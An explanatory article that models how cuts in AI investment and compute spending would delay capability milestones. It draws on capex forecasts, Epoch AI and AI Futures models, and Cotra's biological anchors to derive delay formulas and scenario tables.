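# Modeling how reduced AI investment would delay capability timelines

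## How does money become AI capability?

Models of reduced AI investment estimate how much later AI systems would reach a given level of ability if companies spent less on computing hardware. AI has progressed alongside a steep rise in compute. "Compute" means either computing work, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers), or the capacity to do that work, which they count in chips of a standard type, usually Nvidia's H100. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives an early statement of the view behind the models, that the availability of useful compute matters more to AI progress than anything else. Much of the evidence on these questions comes from Epoch AI, which collects data on AI.

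Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a note by Josh You in Epoch AI's *Publications*. If such budgets shrank, companies would buy fewer chips and capability gains would presumably come later. The length of the delay is not obvious, because several steps lie between spending and a more capable model, and some would continue without new money.

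### From dollars to effective compute

AI investment, measured in dollars per year, pays for chips, the buildings that house them and the power to run them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle at $35 billion for computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026.

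The chips then supply compute, measured in FLOP per second, which companies divide among three uses. Training compute is the FLOP used in a model's final training run. Experiment compute is used to test ideas and do the smaller runs before the final one. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or inside the company. Training and experiment compute together make up R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used 20–30% of global AI compute.

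Training compute alone does not determine how good a model is, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Anson Ho explains the usual way to count it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide of February 2026. Draw capability against training compute as a line. A better method shifts the line to the left by some factor, the compute efficiency gain, and then:

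effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If today's methods are ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in that year's terms. Any figure in effective FLOP therefore needs a stated reference year.

The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that some of the most important methods help more at larger scale, so part of measured algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. It reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but, as Ho points out, does not let a developer go beyond the best model it already has.

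The last step is to turn effective compute into a date. An interactive model from Epoch AI shows the whole chain in its simplest form. It calculates the physical FLOP available in each year from investment and price-performance (the computing capacity that one dollar of hardware buys), then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. In the model, transformative AI arrives in the year when effective FLOP exceeds a fixed requirement. Other models set the requirement differently. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated it from the human brain, while the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the performance of AI systems on software tasks. Like Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, the *AI Futures Model* also includes a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next system.

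### Growth in spending and growth in compute

Companies can buy more compute by spending more or because each dollar buys more. The two growth factors multiply, so if spending doubles in a year and price-performance rises by half, companies buy 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as much compute. If spending stays flat instead, they still buy 1.5 times as much.

The measured rates fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49× per year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that spending on chips grew about 1.7× per year. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so its yearly average is a poor guide to any single year.

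Spending on individual training runs has risen faster than that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× per year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0× to 3.1×). Epoch's dashboard now gives 3.5× per year.

### Stocks and flows

Much confusion about delay comes from mixing up stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of working chips, or installed compute. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as dollars spent, chips bought, or FLOP performed in a year. The 2.5× above is the growth of a flow. A cut in spending reduces the flow of new chips, but existing chips keep working.

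The table below shows a hypothetical industry whose compute purchases have long grown 2.5× per year and reach 100 units in year 0. Adding earlier purchases (40 units the year before, 16 before that, and so on) brings installed compute to 167 units. Price-performance keeps rising 1.5× per year, and for simplicity no chips wear out.

| Yearly spending after year 0 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
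|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.67× per year, as before | 167 | 417 | 1,042 | 2,604 |
| Stays flat | 167 | 317 | 542 | 879 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 167 | 242 | 354 | 523 |

Even when spending halves, installed compute triples in three years, but it reaches only a fifth of what it would have been without the cut. Someone who hears only one of these figures will badly misjudge the delay. Installed compute shrinks only if purchases fall below the rate at which old chips go out of service.

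The size of a training run is the total computation it uses, not a capacity. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took approximately 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a run achieves 40% of that, a developer could complete the Grok 4 run in 100 days with about 145,000 H100s. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would need about ten days at the same 40% rate. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore train a larger model by using more of them or training for longer.

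### How fast the two inputs are growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data to May 2024, found a similar rate of 4–5× per year across several definitions of a leading model, though growth at the frontier was faster before about 2018.

Training runs have therefore grown faster than the supply of new chips (5× against 2.5×), though the two rates cover different periods. This was possible because the largest runs took a rising share of the world's compute and lasted longer. Epoch AI attributes the growth to annual increases of 1.41× in hardware speed, 1.69× in the number of chips and 1.53× in run duration. Longer runs thus account for about a third of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), and they need no additional chips. But runs cannot keep lengthening at this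 pace for long, since a 100-day run would grow to more than two years within five years.

The 5× trend may not have held recently. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year of growth on trend would have brought the largest run to 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, but no run of that size is on record. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may well exist, but Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

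Estimates of algorithmic progress are far less certain. Researchers either pick a capability level and track the minimum compute needed to reach it over time, or fit a statistical model of compute, capability and date. Too few models have known training compute for either approach to work well, and the results can be absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares two models released about a month apart, one trained with a fifth of the other's compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies progress of 5¹²× per year.

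The central estimates still agree that progress is fast:

- A 2024 study of pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, found 3× per year, and Ho gives its updated 95% interval as 1.5× to 64×.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2–6× per year.
- The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* yields 6×, with a range of 2× to 50×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 16× or 60×, depending on how one averages over capability levels.

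*The Closing Window* (2026) therefore cites a range of 3× to 60×. The highest figures measure how quickly later models catch up to a level that someone has already reached. Distillation may make catching up much easier, so these figures probably overstate progress at the frontier, which matters for the date of a new milestone. Ho's best guess, including all phases of training, is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

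Even this may be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The finding is also limited because the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

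With training compute growing 5× per year and algorithms improving 10×, effective compute grows 50× per year, or 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute contributes 0.7 of those 1.7, about 40%. Its share rises to 70% if algorithms improve only 2× per year, and falls below 30% if they improve 50×. A cut in investment directly affects only training compute's share, so any estimate of delay depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain number in the chain.

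### What counts as a milestone

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's **time horizon** as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent completes with a given probability. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length at 50% or 80% success. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

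METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times lack a regular employee's context. Ordinary work is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. METR also has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

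Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**. It reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points per year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. A single score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A high score also doesn't establish that a model is useful at work. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on the institute's own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

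The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the **Automated Coder** milestone as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. More exactly, the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition excludes research taste, which is skill in choosing research directions and in selecting and interpreting experiments. The group tracks research taste separately in the progression to an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, and then to superintelligence. It calls the period from Automated Coder to superintelligence "takeoff".

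**Transformative AI** usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Models like those described above replace this definition with a threshold in effective compute, so they estimate when a sufficiently capable system will be trained and leave out the years that companies and governments might need to put it to use.

### Delay and slowdown

The effect of lower investment can be expressed as a delay or as a slowdown factor. The delay is how many years later a milestone is reached with reduced investment than in the baseline. The slowdown factor is the time needed to get from one milestone to the next with reduced investment, divided by the time needed in the baseline.

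Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032 in the baseline, but in 2032 and 2037 with less money. The first milestone is delayed by two years and the second by five. Getting from the first to the second takes five years instead of two, so the slowdown factor for that step is 2.5. If investment then recovers and the next step takes as long as it would have in the baseline, the slowdown factor returns to 1, but the delay stays at five years. The delay shrinks only if the factor falls below 1, meaning progress is faster than in the baseline.

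## What spending cuts do the scenarios assume, and how soon would they reduce compute?

A model estimates the delay by comparing a baseline spending path with a lower one. The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the cut, because even flat spending counts as a deep cut if the baseline rises steeply enough.

### The baseline

Companies report spending on buildings and equipment as capital expenditure, or capex. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for much of the world's spending on AI data centers, although their capex also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capex at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is also 84% of their capex for the whole of 2024, which must therefore have been about $250 billion. Their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion,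 almost three times the 2024 total. This is growth of 1.7× per year, which matches the rate estimated from figures for chip sales and price-performance.

A wider count by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, covers nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese. It puts their capex at $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, which implies about $465 billion in 2025.

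Forecasts for 2027 differ in which companies they cover, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals:

- TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, 60% more than in 2026. Its earlier forecast was 50%.
- The brokerage JM Financial expects the four US companies to go from $730 billion to $935 billion, up 28%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026).
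- The rating agency Moody's expects the same four plus Oracle and CoreWeave to go from over $800 billion to over $1 trillion, or roughly 25% more, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).
- Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies, which analysts call hyperscalers, goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).
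- The bank UBS forecast in July that growth would slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, as Read reported in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

The companies' spending plans have changed little since October. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of outside capacity and denied any change of plan, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, expects significantly higher capex in 2027. Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029.

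Longer-term forecasts are lower than the recent trend suggests. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites projections of $1 trillion a year for five companies from 2027 through 2030, which would be one more rise followed by a plateau. In November the research firm Capital Economics forecast a fall in AI investment in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The investor Stephanie Link cut her estimate of data-center spending up to 2030 from $7 trillion to $3–4 trillion, as Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. Even her lower estimate exceeds the $2.9 trillion that the four companies would spend in four more years at their present rate.

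OpenAI's projections for compute spending rose during the year while its finances got worse. In February it gave investors a figure of about $600 billion. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a figure of $750 billion by 2030, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) found a figure of $856 billion in an investor presentation from that month. In late November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). The company has also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027,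 according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so it needs outside money to carry out its compute plans.

### Five scenarios

The scenarios below start from the hypothetical industry introduced earlier, in which each year spending grows 67% and price-performance improves 50%. As before, no chips wear out, and a change in spending affects deliveries immediately. The last three columns give compute as a share of its baseline value.

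| Scenario | What changes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth halves | Spending grows 33% per year | 88% | 74% | 60% |
| Spending plateau | Spending stays at its year-0 level for three years | 76% | 52% | 34% |
| Spending halves, then recovers | Half the year-0 level for two years, the full year-0 level in the third, then baseline growth | 58% | 34% | 27% |
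| Compute freeze | New chips only replace old ones | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Tenfold cut in R&D compute | Training and experiment compute drop to a tenth of the baseline | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first four rows refer to installed compute, and the last refers only to R&D compute. A developer's R&D compute could fall tenfold with no drop in total spending if the developer used most of its chips to serve customers. The tenfold cut is a stress test because it happens all at once, whereas a freeze takes two and a half years to open a tenfold gap, which then keeps widening.

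These percentages depend heavily on the baseline. Growth of 67% per year would take the four companies from $730 billion in 2026 to $3.4 trillion in 2029, far above the forecasts just described. If spending would otherwise have grown only 33% per year, a three-year plateau leaves installed compute at 56% of the baseline rather than 34%. A delay relative to the recent trend is therefore not the same as a delay relative to what forecasters now expect.

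### How severe is a plausible cut?

Halved growth is close to the consensus, since JM Financial, Moody's and UBS all expect growth of less than 33% in 2027. These forecasts may be too cautious, because the four companies raised their 2026 guidance from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July. A plateau is also well within the range of published forecasts, though most of them show it starting in 2027 or 2028, after another increase.

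The usual precedent for a deeper spending cut is the telecom bust. US telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fiber. Their capital spending peaked in 2000, fell by roughly half over the next three years, and then recovered slowly. Much of the new fiber stayed "dark" for years, meaning nobody had connected the equipment to send data through it. Other companies later bought some of this capacity cheaply and put it to use.

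JM Financial's analysts see a parallel with the telecom companies in the way AI suppliers now finance their customers. Nvidia, for instance, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-center leases. The analysts think trouble could surface if outside investors stop funding the weaker customers. But the telecom companies built far ahead of demand, whereas AI companies use almost all their computing capacity. Oracle reported 97.9% usage of its AI chips, according to Thoelcke, and CoreWeave's prices for older chips rose 30–50% in a quarter.

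Unused chips would also lose their usefulness faster than unused fiber. With price-performance rising 50% per year, a dollar buys 7.6 times as much computing capacity after five years, so a chip left idle that long loses most of its value. Spare capacity after an AI bust would be useful mainly in the first few years.

If yearly spending halves for two years, the cut is about as large as the telecom one, but spending falls and recovers faster. This seems a reasonable bad case. A compute freeze would be much more extreme. If a fifth of the fleet goes out of service each year, replacing that capacity would cost only about 22% of year-0 spending in the first year, and less in each later year as chips improve. Investors would have to withdraw nearly four-fifths of the money to cause a freeze, so a legal limit on new capacity is a more likely cause.

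### Why a stock crash is not the same as a cut

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI shares could crash without investment falling by much. Hyperscalers tend to have revenues that do not move with the business cycle, so they can keep building when investors lose enthusiasm. Todd adds that this seems less plausible now than when he first made the argument, because capex has grown relative to revenue and companies fund more of it with debt.

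In the autumn of 2026, AI-related stocks fell while orders and sales kept growing. By late November an index of US chip stocks had fallen 40% from its peak, according to NDTV Profit. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value on one Thursday in October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Yet Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October, up 110% from a year earlier. Suppliers of generators, cooling and electrical equipment had similar losses in value, but several reported record or sharply higher orders, according to a Financial Times analysis relayed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أسهم الشركات المستفيدة من طفرة مراكز البيانات تخسر 4.2 تريليون دولار*.

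Todd's argument predicts this, but the evidence is weak so far because most of the spending in those months was decided before prices fell. His second thoughts also look well founded, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by issuing shares, which a lower share price makes more expensive.

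The weaker companies will probably cut first. Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt, but the yield on the 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Better evidence should come in late January, when the large cloud companies start giving guidance for 2027.

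### From a funding decision to a working chip

Even a real cut takes time to reduce the supply of compute. A company that decides to expand has to find a site and power, get permits, build, order chips and install them. Installation is now a small part of that time, since Nvidia's largest customers put its newest systems into production in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

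Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the earlier steps in 2025. They define lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, and they argue that it depends on how much compute a developer wants to add:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
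| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by four to five years as scale grows from $30 million to $300 billion. That is four tenfold increases, so each one adds about a year. Edelman and Ho give the same figure, though near the end of their article they write as if the estimate were eight months, and they consider four months plausible.

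Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to slow growth even without a crash. Returns are uncertain, so investors prefer to fund one stage, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer for that information. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and was growing 2.2× per year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect about 2035. Adding one year per factor of ten to the trend gives only 2032. They get 2035 by letting the extra time accumulate as the stock grows.

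The prediction is sensitive to its assumptions. Investors may not wait for deployment if they can learn enough from benchmarks or early sales. Determined builders can also work much faster than usual, and xAI completed its Colossus data center in 122 days. Capex grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which does not yet look like a slowdown. The table of lead times is more reliable than the forecast and matters most for the effect of a cut.

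If a large data center takes two or three years to build, most of the capacity that opens in 2027 comes from decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Companies that stop approving new projects will still receive what they have already ordered. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its 2026 capex, according to UDN. In mid-2026 the five largest US hyperscalers had $2.8 trillion in commitments that mostly do not count as debt, including about $1 trillion in data-center leases that had not yet begun, according to Key4biz. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its own suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware, with $203 billion due in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. If customers backed out, Nvidia would have a strong reason to cut chip prices rather than leave the parts unused.

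Todd thinks a cut in capex might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then further advances may have attracted new investment. Capital Economics also expects long construction times to spread out any adjustment, as long as demand for AI services holds up.

These commitments could fall through, however, if the companies behind them can't pay. OpenAI has reportedly secured about $750 billion of compute, fifteen times its annualized revenue, and some of its suppliers have borrowed heavily to build it. The investor Paul Kedrosky warns in the Financial Times analysis that some customers may have ordered the same equipment more than once because they expect a shortage, so part of the backlog could disappear. Companies can also finish a building and leave some of it empty. If they cancel chip orders rather than future sites, the cut would reduce compute after a delay closer to six months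 than to two years.

A lag of one to two years seems a fair assumption if nervous investors lead the cut, and about six months if major buyers default. A lag moves every percentage in the scenarios to a later date. With two years of orders on the way, a plateau decided today would leave installed compute at 76% of the baseline after three years, instead of the 34% it would be without a lag. During those two years, the fleet would keep growing at the old rate, and developers could use it for larger training runs.

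## How is a shortfall in training compute converted into years of delay?

A developer that planned a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP and can afford only 10²⁷ is short by a factor of ten. The length of the resulting delay depends on how fast effective compute would otherwise have grown. In the simplest models, a developer reaches a milestone in the year when the effective compute it can afford passes a fixed threshold, so a spending cut delays the milestone.

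### Where investment enters

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. For a neural network roughly as powerful as the human brain, she used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses to process one second's worth of human experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), about 3×10¹⁴, and K·P^α is the number of data points a network of this size needs. H, the "effective horizon length" (different from METR's time horizon), is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, the median requirement ranges from 10³¹ to 10³⁸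 FLOP.

Cotra also considered other comparisons, or "anchors". According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the lowest is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments. The highest is all the computation nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Investment is an input to the second half of Cotra's model, which projects how much compute a developer can afford. The model assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount of compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

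Cotra's spending path depends on how much money companies can raise. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she noted that the relevant companies held $50–100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times as much, and could probably borrow up to half their market value. She therefore estimated that one of them might spend $100 billion on the compute for a final training run by 2040. A long slump in technology shares would directly undercut that estimate.

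Epoch AI's interactive Direct Approach model, described earlier, derives the requirement from scaling laws, which relate an AI model's prediction errors to its size and training data. It estimates how much compute an AI model would need to write a text, as long as a scientific paper, that expert judges could not reliably tell from human work. Other methods may achieve the same ability with less compute, so Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound and shifts its estimates downward.

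In this model, transformative AI arrives once

A × I × F > R

where A is algorithmic efficiency, I is the dollars spent on the training run, F is now FLOP per dollar, and R is the requirement. Investment follows its own equation:

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

S is what spending would be if it kept growing, and L is the most the world economy would support for one training run. Investment is almost equal to S while S is far below L, then levels off just below L as S grows past it. Epoch AI's 80% interval for L runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The model can represent a slump as slower growth in S or as a lower L.

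The model draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the year of arrival, and repeats this many times. The median year is 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warns that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very late dates. The growth rate of spending is also hard to estimate. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range from 34–91% per year to 146–246% after switching from the trend for the largest runs to the trend for all significant ones.

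Newer models also use thresholds. For instance, the AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder.

### Three conversions

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose training compute grows 5× per year (0.70 OOMs) and algorithms improve 3× per year (0.48 OOMs). Effective compute then grows by g = 1.18 OOMs per year. The 3× figure is at the low end of estimates, so the delays below are on the long side. All three conversions assume that algorithms keep improving at this rate regardless of what happens to compute.

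**A one-time shortfall.** Suppose training compute drops k OOMs below the baseline and then grows at the normal rate. The developer is always behind by the time it takes to grow k OOMs:

delay = k / g

A tenfold shortfall in training compute (k = 1) causes a delay of 1/1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. Halving training compute (k = 0.30) causes a delay of about three months. These delays are short because the baseline grows so fast. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5× per year, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raised this to about 12×. With the revised rate, a tenfold shortfall causes a delay of 11 months instead of 2.5 years.

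**A lasting slowdown.** Investment could also stay weak for so long that growth never returns to its old rate. Suppose progress runs at a fraction s of normal speed from now on. A milestone that was T years away in the baseline is now T/s years away, so

delay = T/s − T = T(1/s − 1)

and the slowdown factor is 1/s. If training compute stops growing altogether, only algorithms still improve, at 0.48 of the usual 1.18 OOMs per year. That makes s = 0.41, so progress is about 2.5 times slower. A milestone three years away is delayed by 4.4 years.

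A plateau in spending is milder. If the budget for the largest training run stays flat while chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.5× per year, training compute still grows by 0.18 OOMs per year. Then s = 0.56, the slowdown factor is 1.8, and the same milestone is delayed by 2.4 years.

Both results depend on how fast algorithms improve:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute (OOMs per year) | Delay from a tenfold shortfall | Slowdown factor if training compute stops growing |
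|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.81 | 15 months | 7.1 |
| 3× | 1.18 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 10× | 1.70 | 7 months | 1.7 |
| 50× | 2.40 | 5 months | 1.4 |

The first row is there because Cotra assumed roughly that rate. She based it mainly on a study of image classifiers, adjusted the study's result downward, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's later data, which put the rate at 3×, and treats her underestimate as the main reason her forecast was too late. The same error would make AI progress look far more dependent on investment than it is, because it turns a 2.5-fold slowdown into a sevenfold one.

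CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, once argued that growth in training compute would soon slow because of cost, limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. It expected better hardware and algorithms to help, but thought they were unlikely to make up the whole difference. That is consistent with the formula, in which s is below 1 whenever compute growth slows and algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The predicted slowdown was less accurate, since training compute kept growing at about 5× per year.

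**A temporary slowdown.** Suppose instead that progress runs at speed s for D years and then returns to normal. In those D years the developer makes sD years' worth of normal progress, so for any milestone beyond the slump,

delay = (1 − s)D

If training compute stops growing for three years, the delay is 0.59 × 3 = 1.8 years. The first formula gives the same answer, because training compute ends up 3 × 0.70 = 2.1 OOMs below the baseline, and 2.1/1.18 = 1.8. Both calculations assume that compute then returns to its old growth rate and does not catch up with the baseline.

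A milestone falls after the slump if T is greater than sD, which is 1.2 years in this example. A nearer milestone arrives during the slump, so the formula for a lasting slowdown applies. For instance, a milestone one year away is delayed by 1.5 years.

The delay from a three-year spending plateau depends on which spending stops growing. If the budget for the largest training run stops growing, the delay is 0.44 × 3 = 1.3 years. If total spending on chips stops growing, as in the plateau scenario above, but developers keep lengthening their runs and giving them a larger share of the chips, training compute grows about 3× per year instead of 5×. The delay is then seven months.

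### When the requirement is uncertain

Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires, and Cotra's anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. This uncertainty hardly matters for a one-time shortfall, which delays every later milestone by k/g, or for a temporary slowdown, which delays every milestone after it by (1 − s)D. It matters more for a lasting slowdown, which delays each milestone in proportion to how far away it is.

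The table below applies the formulas to the anchors that AI has not yet passed. It starts from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. After five years of algorithmic progress at 3× per year, that is equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, so AI has already passed the human-lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP. The short, medium and long horizons are ranges of H in Cotra's formula, divided at about 17 minutes and 12 days.

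| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Required FLOP (2020 methods) | Years away in the baseline | Delay if compute stops growing for 3 years | Delay if it never grows again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2.5 | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 3.3 | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3×10³⁴ | 4.6 | 1.8 years | 6.7 years |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 6.7 | 1.8 years | 9.9 years |
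| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10.1 | 1.8 years | 14.8 years |

The dates in the table deserve little trust because they inherit all the uncertainty in Cotra's anchors. But the table does show that to estimate the delay from a three-year slump, a forecaster only needs to know that the milestone is more than about a year away. For a permanent slump, the forecaster has to choose an anchor, since the expected delay is nearly three times as long under the long-horizon anchor as under the short-horizon one.

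A one-time shortfall shifts the whole probability distribution of arrival dates later, while a lasting slowdown stretches it, delaying the latest dates the most. A forecast that gives only a median date therefore leaves out much of the effect of a lasting slowdown.

Hadshar's article gives a real example of this stretching. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) answered questions about several of Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, rather than every 2.5 years as in the version of Cotra's model used for comparison. They also expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Together these changes reduce the growth of affordable compute from 0.24 to 0.11 OOMs per year. With the superforecasters'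 inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050, and Hadshar identifies spending growth as the largest single cause of the difference.

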